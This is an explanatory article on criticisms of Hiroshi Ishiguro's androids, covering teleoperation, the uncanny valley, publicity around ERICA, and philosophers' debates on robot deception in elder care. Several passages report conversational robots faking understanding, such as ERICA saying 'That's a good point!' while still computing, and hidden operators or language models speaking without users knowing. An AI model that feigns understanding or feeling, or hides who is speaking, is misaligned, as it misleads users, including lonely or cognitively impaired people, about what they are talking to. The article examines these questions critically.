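# Criticisms of Hiroshi Ishiguro's androids: deception, hype and the ethics of humanlike robots

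## What has Ishiguro built, and why does he make robots look human?

Hiroshi Ishiguro is a Japanese roboticist who builds androids, which are humanlike robots with silicone skin and moving faces. Several are copies of particular people, including Ishiguro himself. He directs the Intelligent Robotics Laboratory at Osaka University and has done much of his work with Japan's Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute (ATR). His Tokyo company, Avita, develops avatars for businesses. These are robots or on-screen figures that a person operates remotely. The androids have attracted worldwide attention, as well as objections from philosophers and other engineers.

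Ishiguro first wanted to be an oil painter, but gave that up because of mild colour-blindness and went into computer vision, according to *Android Science*, a 2006 profile in Scientific American. As an undergraduate he built a guide robot for blind people. He told the magazine that his question had always been "Why are we living, and what is human?"

### From a copy of his daughter to ERICA

Ishiguro's first android, from about 2002, was a copy of his four-year-old daughter, cast from her body. It had only a few actuators (the devices that move a robot's parts), and its movements were jerky. It was his first trial of copying a real person instead of inventing a face, a method he has used ever since. Nishio, Ishiguro and Hagita gave a practical reason for this method in *Geminoid* (2007), which is that engineers can compare the robot's movements with the original person's.

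Ishiguro next worked with Kokoro, a Tokyo robot maker, to copy an adult, the television newscaster Ayako Fujii. This android, Repliee Q1expo, sat on a stool at the 2005 World Exposition in Aichi. For a few seconds, from several metres away, a Scientific American reporter could hardly tell it from a woman in her thirties. Forty-two air-driven actuators moved its upper body, but it could not walk because they needed a compressor the size of a refrigerator. Many of its sensors (cameras, microphones and floor sensors) were installed in the room around it.

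Researchers used the Repliee androids in experiments on how people react to a humanlike body. People expect a robot with a human face to talk like a human being, and the AI of the time could not do that. Nishio and colleagues called this the bottleneck, and in later androids they got around it by having a human operator speak through the robot.

Ishiguro therefore developed the Geminoid, an android that copies a particular living person and lets that person or someone else speak through it. The name comes from the Latin *geminus*, "twin". His team presented the first one, HI-1, a copy of Ishiguro himself, in July 2006. The team moulded the skin from a cast of him, refined the shape and texture by hand using MRI scans and photographs, and installed 50 actuators, 13 of them in the face. HI-1 cannot walk either; it always sits.

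Geminoid F, a copy of a woman whose identity Ishiguro has not revealed, followed in 2010. It had 12 actuators, compared with its predecessor's 46, according to Popular Science's *Japanese Geminoid F Bot Realistically Mimics Human Facial Expressions, Speech* (2010). It had a far smaller range of movement but a convincing smile. Osaka University's *Geminoid*, the laboratory's own page, says the machines are for studying human beings, the operator as much as the people who talk to the robot. Geminoid F has also acted in the play *Sayonara*, where it recites poems to a dying girl. In Nautilus's *How Human Is Human?* (2026), Ishiguro recalled audiences in tears. By contrast, his Telenoid, a small remote-controlled robot with a bald head and stumps for limbs, has only the minimum of human features.

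ERICA, which dates from 2015, looks like a young woman and has a synthetic voice. Its name stands for ERATO Intelligent Conversational Android, after the research programme behind it. Milhorat, Lala and colleagues (2017) wrote that the aim was for ERICA to hold a long, humanlike conversation on a variety of topics without an operator. The Geminoids had avoided this problem by relying on human operators.

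More recently Ishiguro has been working on an android of the novelist Natsume Sōseki, who was violent towards his family. The researchers argued at length over whether the android should be violent too. Ishiguro proposed treating it like a statue, which shows the good side of the dead.

### How a person speaks through an android

In teleoperation, a person elsewhere controls a robot, speaking and moving through it. Nishio and colleagues described how this works for HI-1. The operator sits in front of two monitors, which show the robot and its surroundings, and wears headphones that carry sound from the robot's location. A microphone picks up the operator's voice. The system encodes the voice and sends it over the internet to a central computer, the Geminoid server, which passes it to the robot.

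For the lips, an infrared motion-capture system tracks the corners of the operator's mouth, and software converts their positions into commands for the robot's face. The software can't copy the movements directly because the robot's face has far fewer actuators than a human face has muscles, and air-driven actuators respond slowly. The engineers therefore watched how Ishiguro's lips move when he talks and based the conversion rules on that. The server also delays the voice slightly so the lips can keep up.

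Nobody could steer 50 actuators by hand in real time, so the operator of HI-1 triggers each larger gesture, such as a nod or a look in some direction, with a mouse click. Geminoid F made control more direct. A camera tracks the operator's facial expression and head angle, and software translates both into commands for the robot. Telenoid needs only a laptop and a headset with sensors.

The Geminoid server automatically generates blinking, breathing and other slight body movements, and blends them with the operator's commands. It uses one set of movements when the robot is "speaking" and another when it is "listening". Even when Ishiguro speaks through HI-1, software controls its blinking and breathing.

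The same division of labour appears in newer robots that nobody would mistake for people. At the 2025 World Expo in Osaka, researchers from Kyoto and Osaka Universities showed Teleco, a small robot with a screen for a face, on a wheeled base. Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2026) reported in *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* that its operator saw video from a camera on the robot's chest and heard sound from microphones on its head, after software had filtered out crowd noise. The operator could turn the robot and raise or lower it but, for safety, could not drive it forward. The operator could also press one of three buttons to have a second, automatic robot ask the visitor for more details, suggest something different, or support the operator. The second robot then rolled forward and spoke a sentence that the language model GPT-4.1 had just composed.

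### Where the words come from

A visitor to the Teleco stand therefore talked to both a person and a program within five minutes. Over the years, the words Ishiguro's androids speak have come from four sources, and people can't tell from an android's face which one is in use.

An android's words can come from four sources. An operator may supply them, as with HI-1 in 2006. They may come from a script. Repliee Q1expo played prerecorded sentences, and Geminoid F can run through a set routine. The third source is dialogue software, which analyses what a person has said and works out when to murmur assent or which question to ask next. ERICA ran on such software for years. The fourth is a language model, an AI system trained on text that produces replies in conversation. A language model now generates the replies of Ishiguro's own Geminoid, and one supplied ERICA's replies at the Expo.

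These four ways of running an android differ in how much a conversation shows about the machine. An android with an operator converses as well as its operator does. A scripted one can sound fluent without processing anything said to it. Only in the other two does the quality of the conversation depend on software that responds to the person.

In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, researchers deliberately lead people to believe that a machine acts by itself while a hidden person controls it. Maure and Bruno (2025) noted that the "wizard" is usually the experimenter and may control everything the robot does or only a part, such as its speech. The method lets researchers study how people would behave with a robot that nobody can yet build. Ishiguro's teleoperated android HI-1 fits this description only if visitors believe that it acts by itself. When they know that Ishiguro is talking to them through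 it, the android is closer to an elaborate telephone.

*Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* (Elmers, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 recorded sessions in which a hidden operator spoke for the android ERICA with 100 in which dialogue software did. In both, ERICA listened while people talked about food, travel or the pandemic. People spoke a little faster with the hidden operator (6.6 written characters a second, against 6.0) and laughed in more of their stretches of speech (4.0%, against 2.4%). The team had gathered the recordings over several years, so other things may have changed as well. But ERICA's body and what people believed about it were the same in both conditions, so the quality of the conversation is the most likely reason for the difference.

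### Android science

Ishiguro has given two reasons for making robots look human. The practical one is that he thinks people communicate most naturally with something that looks like a person. In 2006 he called robots "information media" whose main future role would be to interact with people. Nishio and colleagues imagined Geminoids working as clerks, with a few operators in charge of hundreds of them and stepping in only when a customer wanted something unusual. Ishiguro also hoped to send a robot copy of himself to classes and meetings.

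His other reason is scientific and matters more to him. Robots of the early 2000s looked mechanical, so researchers could not tell whether people were reacting to a robot's looks or to its movements. An android with a convincing body lets them keep the looks fixed and vary the rest. In what Ishiguro calls android science, researchers build a humanlike body, observe how people react to it, and learn from those reactions what makes people feel that a person is present. They then use the findings to build the next android.

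In one experiment with Repliee, Ishiguro drew back a curtain for two seconds and asked people to name the colour of a cloth behind it. He had not told them that the android would be sitting there too. When it kept still, 70 percent realised that they had seen a robot. When it made the tiny movements that people make without noticing, only 30 percent did. Slight movement made the android more likely to pass as human, at least in a glimpse. Other tests concerned eye movements. People tend to look away from a conversation partner while they think, and they did so with Repliee as well. Ishiguro's group took this as a possible measure of how human an android seems.

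With the Geminoid, the question narrowed to what makes people feel that a particular person is there. The Japanese word for this presence is *sonzai-kan*. Researchers can separate what they call "body" and "mind" by changing the operator and keeping the robot, or by cutting one channel between the two to see what is lost. When visitors poked HI-1 in the face, Ishiguro felt poked, although the system gave him no tactile feedback. In *Can a Teleoperated Android Represent Personal Presence?*, Nishio, Ishiguro and Hagita had children, including Ishiguro's daughter, talk with the Geminoid. The children gradually got used to it, but it only partly conveyed the operator's presence.

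Ishiguro has since widened the claim. In an interview published as *The Blurring of the Boundaries between Humans and Robots* (Jiang, Cheng and Ishiguro, 2022), he said that emotion, consciousness and social life are hard to understand from the bottom up, as brain science attempts. Simulating them in a robot, he said, may give hints even where real understanding fails. He does not regard fooling people as the test, and told Nautilus that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a text conversation, is meaningless because nobody has a definition of a human to test against. In 2006 he told Scientific American that an android might confuse people for a few seconds but could not keep that up for a day.

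### The uncanny valley

The oldest objection to robots of this kind came from another Japanese roboticist, Masahiro Mori, in 1970, decades before Ishiguro built one. Mori proposed that people feel more affinity for a robot the more human it looks, until the likeness is close but still imperfect. Affinity then drops abruptly into revulsion, and recovers only as the robot becomes indistinguishable from a healthy person. He called the drop the uncanny valley, and gave the example of an artificial hand that looks real but feels limp and cold when someone shakes it. In the essay, whose authorised English version is Mori (2012), *The Uncanny Valley*, he advised designers to aim for the first peak in affinity, with a moderately humanlike robot, rather than risk causing revulsion by pursuing a closer likeness.

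Mori had not changed his mind four decades later. In an interview with Kageki (2012), *An Uncanny Mind*, he said that he always told designers to stop there, and that a robot exactly like a human did not interest him. He did not name Ishiguro, and he described the valley more as advice than as a scientific statement. MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, cited a pooled analysis of 247 measured effects, which found that the uncanny valley effect is large. MacDorman, a former collaborator of Ishiguro, also contrasted the Geminoid with Mori's warning.

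When Jiang and colleagues put Mori's view to him, Ishiguro replied that some people prefer humanlike robots and others cute ones, so there should be different kinds. He attributed the unease to a mismatch. People judge whether something is human by its looks, speech and movements together, and one clumsy movement is enough to disturb them. A robot that only has to talk has less to get wrong, and he said that for this purpose ERICA is not uncanny at all and has crossed the valley, though only for certain situations and uses.

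He gave no measurements for ERICA. Early visitors' reactions to HI-1 give some informal support: most took it for a person at first, grew nervous when they saw it was a robot, and relaxed soon after they began talking to it. But a human operator was speaking through the robot, and Nishio and colleagues left open whether the Geminoid had overcome the uncanny valley. Mori's objection is about whether people feel at ease with an android. The later disputes are about whether androids make machines seem more intelligent than they are, whether humanlike robots deceive the old people who use them, and whether an android could ever count as a person.

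## Do his androids make machines seem more intelligent than they are?

In MIT Technology Review's *Robots Aren't as Smart as You Think* (2017), Angelica Lim argued that Ishiguro's androids make machines seem more intelligent than they are. Lim teaches computing science at Simon Fraser University in Canada and had earlier written AI software for SoftBank Robotics, which sells the humanoid robot Pepper. She described a Japanese-style café in Osaka where an android in a kimono greeted her, took her order and called out "One tea!" to the barista. Lim knew that the android understood nothing and assumed that somebody upstairs was controlling it, but a passer-by might not have known. The android was one of Ishiguro's teleoperated Geminoids, which she called "superbly crafted silicon marionettes".

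Lim started from a finding by researchers in Italy and Australia that people attribute experiences and intentions to a robot simply because of how it looks. She thought the AI of 2017 had no real understanding. A convincing face therefore leads people to overestimate the machine, and she suspected that newspaper talk of robot uprisings came from the same confusion. She worried that frightened people would reject robots that could spare them dull work.

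She proposed that testers talk to a robot for a set time, as judges do in Turing-test contests for chatbots. A robot that ran for up to 25 minutes without testers noticing that it was not human would be labelled "Turing 25". Any robot that a person operates at all times would have to be labelled as such. She also cited British principles of robotics from 2010, under which users should always be able to "lift the curtain" and see how a robot works.

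The label for teleoperated robots is more useful than "Turing 25". With it, customers learn that a person is controlling the robot, which the owner knows but they have no way of seeing. "Turing 25" would measure how long a robot can pass for human, so the best score would go to the robot that misleads people longest, which is what Lim objects to.

Experiments with ERICA suggest that Lim was right about the passer-by, although she did not report meeting anyone whom the café android had fooled. In *An Attentive Listening System with Android ERICA*, Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2020) had 20 people aged 70 to 90 talk to the android for seven minutes twice, once with dialogue software running it and once with a hidden human operator. The participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they thought a human had been operating the robot. The average rating was 2.9 with the human operator and 3.3 with the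 software, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Ishiguro has described a similar test. In a 2020 Goethe-Institut interview, *Reality is catching up to science fiction*, he said that 11 people had talked to ERICA and then guessed whether a robot or a hidden person had been speaking. Three were certain they had spoken to a real person. He mentioned this as an achievement, but Lim would count those three people as misled.

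### Looks and publicity

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, proposed a related rule for designers in his 2024 essay *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*. He wrote that people judge from a robot's appearance what it can do and how clever it is, and will not accept a robot that falls short of those expectations. A Roomba is a flat disc with a handle, so people don't expect it to climb stairs. By the same rule, a face with lips and moving eyes leads people to expect that the machine can see, follow a conversation and reply sensibly.

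Brooks does not mention Ishiguro, and he limits the rule to robots that people pay for. In a laboratory, he notes, graduate students are there to help the robot and explain what it can't yet do. The rule therefore exempts most of Ishiguro's experiments, but it does apply to an android that takes orders in a café, where nobody has told the customers about its limits.

Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan who wrote *Robo sapiens japanicus*, a book on robots in Japan, criticized robot publicity in an interview with Daniel White, though she did not name Ishiguro. She said that most robots for civilian consumers are one-off prototypes, and that the people who make "amazing" robot videos edit them heavily, speed them up and stage situations unlike real life. She said overselling had already helped to close several robot companies, and she held researchers and writers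 responsible as well as engineers.

Robertson also objects that roboticists, most of them men, build conventional gender roles into their machines from the start. In a 2010 article quoted in *Tomoko Tamari interviews Jennifer Robertson on robo-sexism in Japan*, she called humanoid robots "the vanguard of posthuman sexism". ERICA, a young female receptionist, fits the complaint well. According to HuffPost, Ishiguro composed the android's face by averaging pictures of 30 beautiful women.

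### The film "b"

ERICA also attracted some publicity of the kind Robertson describes. In 2020, film producers announced that it would star in *b*, a $70 million science-fiction film about an artificially intelligent woman who escapes her creators' control. They believed it would be the first film to rely on a fully autonomous AI actor, according to Deccan Herald's *The star of this $70 million sci-fi film is a robot*. Matthew Helderman, whose company was helping to fund the film, said that ERICA at first "didn't understand what acting was". He said the team had taught it in daily sessions over more than two years, during which it asked why it should say a line more loudly or more softly.

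Sam Khoze, one of the producers, told a similar story about method acting. But in a remark that HuffPost reprinted, he said the sessions included "controlling the speed of her movements", which sounds like people programming a machine.

Ishiguro contradicted the main claim. When the Goethe-Institut interviewer asked how a conversational robot would act in a film, he answered, "ERICA will not be acting." He said ERICA would be the main character but would not appear in every shot, and that he thought of it as an object. In an email that Deccan Herald quoted, he wrote that ERICA does not understand things or work as humans do, "So she always makes believe to be human."

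Work that engineers published on ERICA that July supports him. Inoue and colleagues described listening software that formed its questions by attaching a question word to the latest noun a person had used. It could produce "Which museum?" but not a question about ERICA's own delivery of a line. If ERICA did say what Helderman remembered, a script or an operator most likely supplied the words. Still, Ishiguro did not distance himself from the publicity. He told the Goethe-Institut that he felt honoured by the film and believed ERICA could speak to a stranger "better than most of us can".

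The producers had filmed some of ERICA's scenes in Japan in 2019 and hoped to shoot the rest in Europe in June 2021. In 2020 they still had no director or human actors, according to GamesRadar's *An A.I. robot has been cast as the lead*. The coverage stops that year, and there is no sign that the film ever came out.

### What ERICA does without an operator

The anthropologist Kristian Hoeck spent a year in Ishiguro's two laboratories. In *Hvordan mennesker og robotter kalibreres i forhold til hinanden* (Danish for "How people and robots are calibrated to each other"), he calls the android ERICA "semi-autonomous" and studies how researchers stage its meetings with people. Engineers' papers show how much the software does.

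In the 2020 version, ERICA's main job was to listen. Ten times a second, a statistical model used the pitch and loudness of the speaker's voice, but not the words, to estimate whether a murmur such as "un" (roughly "yeah") would fit within the next half-second. For fuller replies, the software searched the words it had recognised. If one was on a list of positive or negative terms, ERICA said "That is good" or "That is bad". Otherwise it might turn the latest noun into a question or repeat it. If none of these replies was available, it said "I see", and after four seconds of silence it asked a question the engineers had written in advance. Another model judged from the words whether the speaker had finished, and ERICA waited longer after a hesitation.

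ERICA sometimes replied as a polite listener might. When a man said he had waited an hour on a plane, it answered "One hour." But when someone said that a trip remained in their heart, it answered "Heart." About nine in ten of its utterances were murmurs or stock phrases like "I see". Two evaluators checked most of the other replies and judged 58.2% of those appropriate.

The old people who took part were more generous. They gave the software 5.0 out of 7 for understanding what they said, although the speech recogniser got about one word in three wrong. The software scored about as well as the operators, two amateur actresses, on encouraging them to talk and listening with focus. The operators did better on understanding (5.9) and empathy (5.8, against 5.1). Inoue and colleagues had told the actresses to keep to the same kinds of reply as the software, so the gap would probably have been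 wider if they had talked freely. These ratings are good evidence for Lim's charge, because people credited the machine with understanding when it repeated nouns and murmured at the right moments.

But they don't show how much of the credit was due to ERICA's humanlike body, because everyone in the experiment met the same body. Ishii, Winata and colleagues (2021), in *ERICA*, came closer to an answer. They had people talk by video call to ERICA and also to Nora, an animated character on a screen. People rated ERICA as significantly more empathetic, and put this down to its facial expressions and gestures. Some said that the gestures reflected their own emotions. In fact the software produced the gestures without any regard to what the person felt. (Only 52.6% preferred ERICA overall, largely because it was slow to answer.)

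People respond differently to software and a human operator, even if they can't tell which they have met. As well as the listening sessions, Elmers and colleagues compared 29 practice job interviews run by a hidden operator with 44 run by software. Interviewees murmured agreement in 17.1% of their stretches of speech with the operator and 9.5% with the software, and laughed in 2.5% and 0.5%. The team also trained programs to predict, from one stretch of a person's speech, whether an operator or software was running ERICA. For the interviews, the best program was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for one that always gave the same answer. For the listening sessions, the figures were 71% and 64%.

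ERICA's software can also hide its failures. In *Human-Like Embodied AI Interviewer* (2024), Pang, Fu and colleagues used ERICA and the much less humanlike Teleco to interview people at a conference of dialogue researchers. When the system needed time to compute, the robot filled the gap with a phrase from a fixed list, such as "That's a good point!" When it heard a voice but could not recognise any words, it might say "mhmm". These responses imply that the robot has followed the speaker's point when it has not.

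Of the 42 people interviewed, 29 described the experience as positive, and two complained about the robot's fixed questions, among other things. The researchers had switched off the language model's follow-up questions to keep the interviews comparable. Participants gave much of this feedback to the robots themselves, which may have made it kinder. The figures combine both robots.

By the 2025 World Expo in Osaka, a language model had taken over composing what ERICA said. In September 2026, Lala and colleagues described how ERICA talked there with two seated visitors, listening to each in turn for about a minute. One model used the sound of the voices to predict continuously when ERICA should murmur, nod or speak, while GPT-4.1 wrote short replies such as "What kind of ramen did you eat?" GPT-4.1 then summarised what each visitor had said and wrote a question to get the two of them talking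 to each other. In one conversation, a woman complained about the heat and the queues, and her mother thanked her for the outing. ERICA asked the daughter what she thought of her mother's words, and the daughter replied that she didn't usually say so, but she had a great mother.

A list of nouns and question words could not have produced that exchange. The language model made ERICA a far better talker, and the team counted 513 such interactions in six days. They did not evaluate them formally, for privacy reasons, so the evidence that the replies were coherent and relevant is their own observation. ERICA also controlled the format, dealing with visitors one at a time, and the system still could not work out whom a remark was meant for. Because the chairs stood in fixed places, the software could direct ERICA's eyes towards people without any visual information.

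### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Brooks's rule predicts that people will react badly to a robot that seems more capable than it is. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested a similar prediction in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. Fifty men talked with Pepper, a robot with a head and arms that nobody would mistake for a person, while a hidden operator controlled it from a script. For half of the men, Pepper gestured, made eye contact and nodded; for the others, it said the same things without moving.

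Each man had three sessions. He chatted with the robot, chose the most useful object for surviving on a desert island, and ranked five paintings. The robot tried to change his mind about both choices. It made sense in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with bad logic. The researchers recorded activity at the front of the brain with a sensor worn on the forehead, measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva, asked the men about trust, and counted how often they took the robot's advice.

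Trust in both versions fell sharply after the errors, and the robot's influence on decisions dropped by more than half. The expressive robot's errors also raised activity in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds, and the men with more oxytocin trusted that robot less. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* interprets this as a reaction to someone breaking a social rule. The motionless robot's errors seemed to register more as technical faults. Ewart de Visser, one of the researchers, said that expressiveness raises expectations that the robot then fails to meet.

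This supports Brooks, though all the participants were men, Pepper isn't an android, and the link from brain activity through oxytocin to trust came from exploratory analysis. The study also suggests a limit to Lim's worry, because people quickly lower their opinion of a robot that talks nonsense. But they have less chance to notice the nonsense if an android says "That's a good point!" while its software is still processing.

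### Ishiguro on operators and language models

Ishiguro has been open about teleoperation. At a robotics conference in Denmark in 2016, he described sending his robot double abroad to give lectures and using it to address the parliament of Chile. The Robot Report (2016) quoted him as saying that he had operated the robot from Japan because it could not deal with complicated questions. He called full autonomy the goal. He also said that the robot in an android play that had moved its audience was running "a simple computer program".

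Ishiguro made these remarks a year before Lim's article, so he was not replying to it. They show that he did not pretend to other engineers that his android double could think, but they don't help a café customer who has never heard him speak.

He also regards remote control as useful in its own right. In the same talk he imagined a person who cannot walk taking part in society through an android. On this view, the android exists so that its operator can act through it, and disclosing on a sign that a person is speaking would not hurt the business and might even attract customers.

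Other advantages he listed are harder to reconcile with such a sign. Men who are too proud to ask shop staff for help will ask a robot many questions, he said, and robots can sell more than people can. "Robots never tell a lie", he added, comparing them with vending machines, whose change Japanese customers never count. People who trust an android for this reason think no person is involved. If a salesperson is speaking through it, they are mistaken, and the label Lim wanted would correct that mistake but lose some sales.

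Part of her argument is now out of date because the technology has changed. In March 2026 Ishiguro told Nautilus that his double now runs on a language model. He has loaded it with his books and media interviews, and he uses it to give conference lectures and teach classes at Osaka University. "It is now more clever than me," he said, and students like talking to it because it can answer any kind of question. Ten years earlier it couldn't do that, so he had to operate the robot himself.

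Lim's picture of an empty machine behind a clever face is out of date, because she was describing the AI of 2017, which she compared to giant rulebooks. A current language model can answer questions on most subjects better than most people. A robot's face adds nothing to that ability, since the same model would give the same answers on a phone. Lim also warned that putting a chatbot inside a robot would not be enough, because gaze, gestures and tone of voice have to vary naturally and fit together. This is still a weakness, and some of the dialogue researchers whom ERICA and Teleco interviewed in 2024 found the synthetic "mhmm" unnatural.

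Her demand that people should know who or what is speaking has become more pressing. The Geminoid used to speak an operator's words. Now its words may be Ishiguro's own, or they may be sentences that a model wrote in his style and that he has never said or checked. Students who hear the Geminoid give an opinion have good reason to ask whose opinion it is.

Lim's label would not settle that, because it covers only robots that a person operates at all times. The Teleco stand at the Expo, which paired an operated robot with an automatic one, would have needed a different label. So would a robot that usually runs on a model and calls in a person when it gets stuck. The simplest remedy would be for the robot to indicate whether a person or a program is speaking each time this changes. When the Nautilus reporter arrived at Ishiguro's office building in Tokyo, a smiling female avatar on a screen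 asked for the reporter's details. The reporter went to find a person instead, and it is unclear from the published account whether someone was operating the avatar.

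## Do humanlike robots deceive people, and is that wrong in elder care?

Lim wanted a label to tell customers that a person was speaking through a robot. Without one, customers may believe something false about the robot even though nobody has lied to them. Philosophers disagree about whether that is deception. The question matters most in elder care, where many users are lonely or have dementia, and where Ishiguro's colleagues have tried out Telenoid.

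### What counts as deception

The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper define deception narrowly, as "the intentional creation of false beliefs". They think a robot's designers deceive people only if they lead them to believe the robot is a real human or animal, and that this is wrong only when it manipulates someone for the deceiver's benefit. They see no deception in Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts old people, because its makers never meant anyone to think it was a real seal.

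In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021), Amanda and Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield reject the view that deception requires intent. They argue that a false belief is enough. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly because it has the markings of the inedible monarch, although the butterfly intends nothing. Toymakers designed baby dolls for children, yet some people with dementia believe that their doll is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their bed for it. By the same reasoning, a resident who believes that a robot cares about her has been deceived, whatever its engineers intended.

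The Sharkeys think this kind of deception is wrong when it does harm, and that developers share the blame for harm they should have foreseen. But they don't object to an audience enjoying the illusion at a robot show, and they accept evidence that Paro improves the health and well-being of vulnerable people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow is stricter. He holds that an imaginary relationship with a robot violates a duty to see the world as it is, which would rule out even a comforting relationship.

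The Sharkeys criticise social robots in general. They cite Ishiguro only once, for a 2006 paper, when they concede that people rarely mistake a robot for a human unless they see it very briefly. The evidence for this most likely comes from his curtain experiment, in which a two-second glimpse of a slightly moving android fooled most people. Scientific American's account of the experiment doesn't include the number of participants.

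*Composition and Evaluation of the Humanlike Motions of an Android* (Noma, Saiwaki and colleagues, 2006) reports a similar test that included a real person for comparison. Participants saw a motionless android, a moving android or a seated human for one or two seconds. They judged the human to be human most often, then the moving android, then the motionless one. Neither test measured what people believe after an hour's conversation or weeks of daily contact.

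A resident without dementia is therefore unlikely to mistake an android for a human for long. She is more likely to believe that it understands her, likes her or keeps her secrets, and Sorell and Draper's definition doesn't cover those beliefs.

Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* classifies robots' deceptions by what they are about. A medical robot that misleads patients about their health to sell them treatment deceives them about the outside world ("external state deception"). A robot may also signal a feeling or ability that it lacks ("superficial state deception") or conceal one that it has ("hidden state deception"). His example of concealment is a robot that turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. Any of these counts as deception only if the signal breaks the expectations people normally attach to it and serves an ulterior purpose of the robot or somebody behind it.

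John Danaher, then at the National University of Ireland in Galway, argues that the superficial kind is usually not deception at all. Nobody can look into another person's mind, so people judge love or concern by behaviour. If a robot consistently shows affection in every way a friend would, he thinks people are entitled to treat the affection as genuine. He calls this view ethical behaviourism. It concerns the evidence for mental states and leaves open what minds are made of.

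But with robots there is evidence besides behaviour, because engineers know how the software works. In 2020, ERICA's engineers knew that it said "That is good" because a word was on a list. Danaher can reply that he requires complete and consistent behaviour, and that a longer conversation would have exposed the list. That protects his theory, but it does little to help an old person who has formed an opinion of the robot after seven minutes.

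### An android that says "I missed you"

Suppose an android greets a lonely resident with the words "I missed you". If she knows that a volunteer is speaking through it, the words are the volunteer's, as they would be on the telephone. They may be a white lie, but the robot adds no further deception. Sorell and Draper would see no deception by the robot's designers, and Danaher would have little reason to object either. The Sharkeys would want to know whether she remembers that a volunteer is speaking, because a person with dementia may forget this within minutes and believe that the machine missed her.

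If the operator is hidden, the resident thinks she is alone with a machine and may tell it things she would not tell staff. The Sharkeys would count her belief as deception and ask what harm it does. In Danaher's scheme, the robot's apparent independence is hidden state deception because it conceals a human listener, and he considers such deception a form of betrayal. He would also ask whose motives the robot's words serve, a question he names after Cyrano de Bergerac, who writes another man's love letters in Rostand's play. Sorell and Draper's position is harder to apply, because somebody has intentionally given the resident a false belief, but she believes that no human is involved, not that the robot is human.

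If a language model composes the greeting, there is no operator to hide. Sorell and Draper would still see no deception, as long as nobody wants her to take the android for a person. The Sharkeys would see deception if she believes that the android missed her. Danaher's theory seems to permit the greeting, but "I missed you" does poorly on his own test because it conflicts with the rest of the android's behaviour, unless the engineers have given it a memory and some way of asking after her. People who miss someone ask where she is or look forward to her return, while a language model only responds to text it receives and does nothing about her in between. "It's good to see you" would be easier to defend.

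The Sharkeys' approach is the most practical for a care home because staff can find out what residents believe and whether they are doing well, but can't check what a designer intended.

### Telenoid at lunch in Denmark

Ishiguro introduced Telenoid, a remote-controlled robot, in 2010. The first model was about 80 centimetres tall, weighed 5 kilograms and had a doll-like face. Its makers left out signs of age and sex so that the listener could imagine whoever was speaking.

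Damholdt, Nørskov and colleagues (2015), in *Attitudinal Change in Elderly Citizens Toward Social Robots*, tested Telenoid at a Danish rehabilitation centre with people who were eating poorly and did not have dementia. The robot sat across the table from each of them at lunch for up to three days, while an occupational therapist spoke through it from the next room. The researchers told seven participants about the operator but did not tell another seven. They also planned a group who would have lunch with a member of staff, but dropped it after recruiting only three people.

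Participants' attitudes to robots did not change significantly between the questionnaires given before and after, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The largest difference was on questions about practical trust, such as whether participants would take Telenoid's advice on medicines. The informed group's score rose by 1.6 points, while the uninformed group's fell by 2.9. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that telling people about the operator makes them trust the robot less.

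Video recordings showed that both groups hesitated at first but warmed to the robot, and by the second lunch many greeted it like an acquaintance. One man named it Sussi and a woman called it Robert. Another man, from the uninformed group, said he hoped it had gotten enough electricity, and the therapist answered with a little laugh that it had gotten what it needed. Later he dropped some food and said he was no longer shy, because "I know you are just sitting here as a robot".

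If he meant that literally, a therapist was watching and listening while he felt unobserved. The researchers had told the operators to answer truthfully if anyone asked how Telenoid worked, but nobody did. The researchers explained it to everyone afterwards. Damholdt and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have guessed how the robot worked from the way it talked, but nobody asked them what they had believed.

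### Telenoid and dementia in Osaka

Kuwamura, Nishio and Sato (2016), in *Can We Talk through a Robot As if Face-to-Face?*, studied three women with Alzheimer's disease, aged 85, 93 and 96, in an Osaka group home. On ten occasions, each woman talked with a gerontology student both face to face and through the Telenoid robot, for up to 15 minutes each way. The student and a student observer then rated the conversation from 1 to 5.

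The 96-year-old seemed more cheerful with Telenoid than face to face (the observers rated her 4.5 against 3.5), and she hugged and kissed the robot. But the observers rated the quality of the conversation lower with Telenoid, at 3.1 against 3.8. The 93-year-old also seemed more cheerful with the robot, though less clearly so. The youngest, who had severe dementia, played peekaboo with Telenoid, but the students said she talked less through it.

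All three women apparently treated Telenoid as a child or a baby, despite its neutral design. The students encouraged this, and often used a voice changer to sound more like a child. This may be deception even by Sorell and Draper's standard, since the students altered their voices on purpose for women who seemed to think they were holding a child. The home's manager, the doctor and the families gave consent. By the Sharkeys' test, the women may have come to no harm, and two apparently enjoyed themselves. But the study measured mood and behaviour over short periods, not the harms the Sharkeys have in mind.

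Kuwamura and colleagues say the study can't show that the robot itself made the difference. The same students held both kinds of conversation, so one kind may have affected the other. They also knew which kind they were rating. The residents forgot earlier meetings, so Telenoid may have stayed new to them for three months. To find out whether the robot itself matters, researchers would have to compare Telenoid with another robot, or with a soft doll and a loudspeaker.

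Colleagues of Ishiguro took part in both trials, and neither trial reported how many people refused the robot. In Denmark, staff invited people to volunteer, so those who disliked robots could decline. In Osaka, the students stopped when a resident was unwilling to talk. The trials are good evidence that some old people will happily talk to Telenoid in short, supervised sessions, but they don't show what happens when a care home uses one every day for a year.

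### The feared harms and Ishiguro's defence

The Sharkeys' most serious fear is that a robot will reduce human company, because relatives and carers may believe it meets a resident's need for companionship and visit less. Ishiguro's best defence is that a teleoperated robot carries a real person's voice. Ishiguro and Nishio wrote in *Building artificial humans to understand humans* that visitors accepted Ishiguro's Geminoid as him in less than five minutes of conversation. At the Osaka home, volunteers came only once or twice a month and talked with a few of the residents. With a robot they could talk from their own homes, which would mean more human contact.

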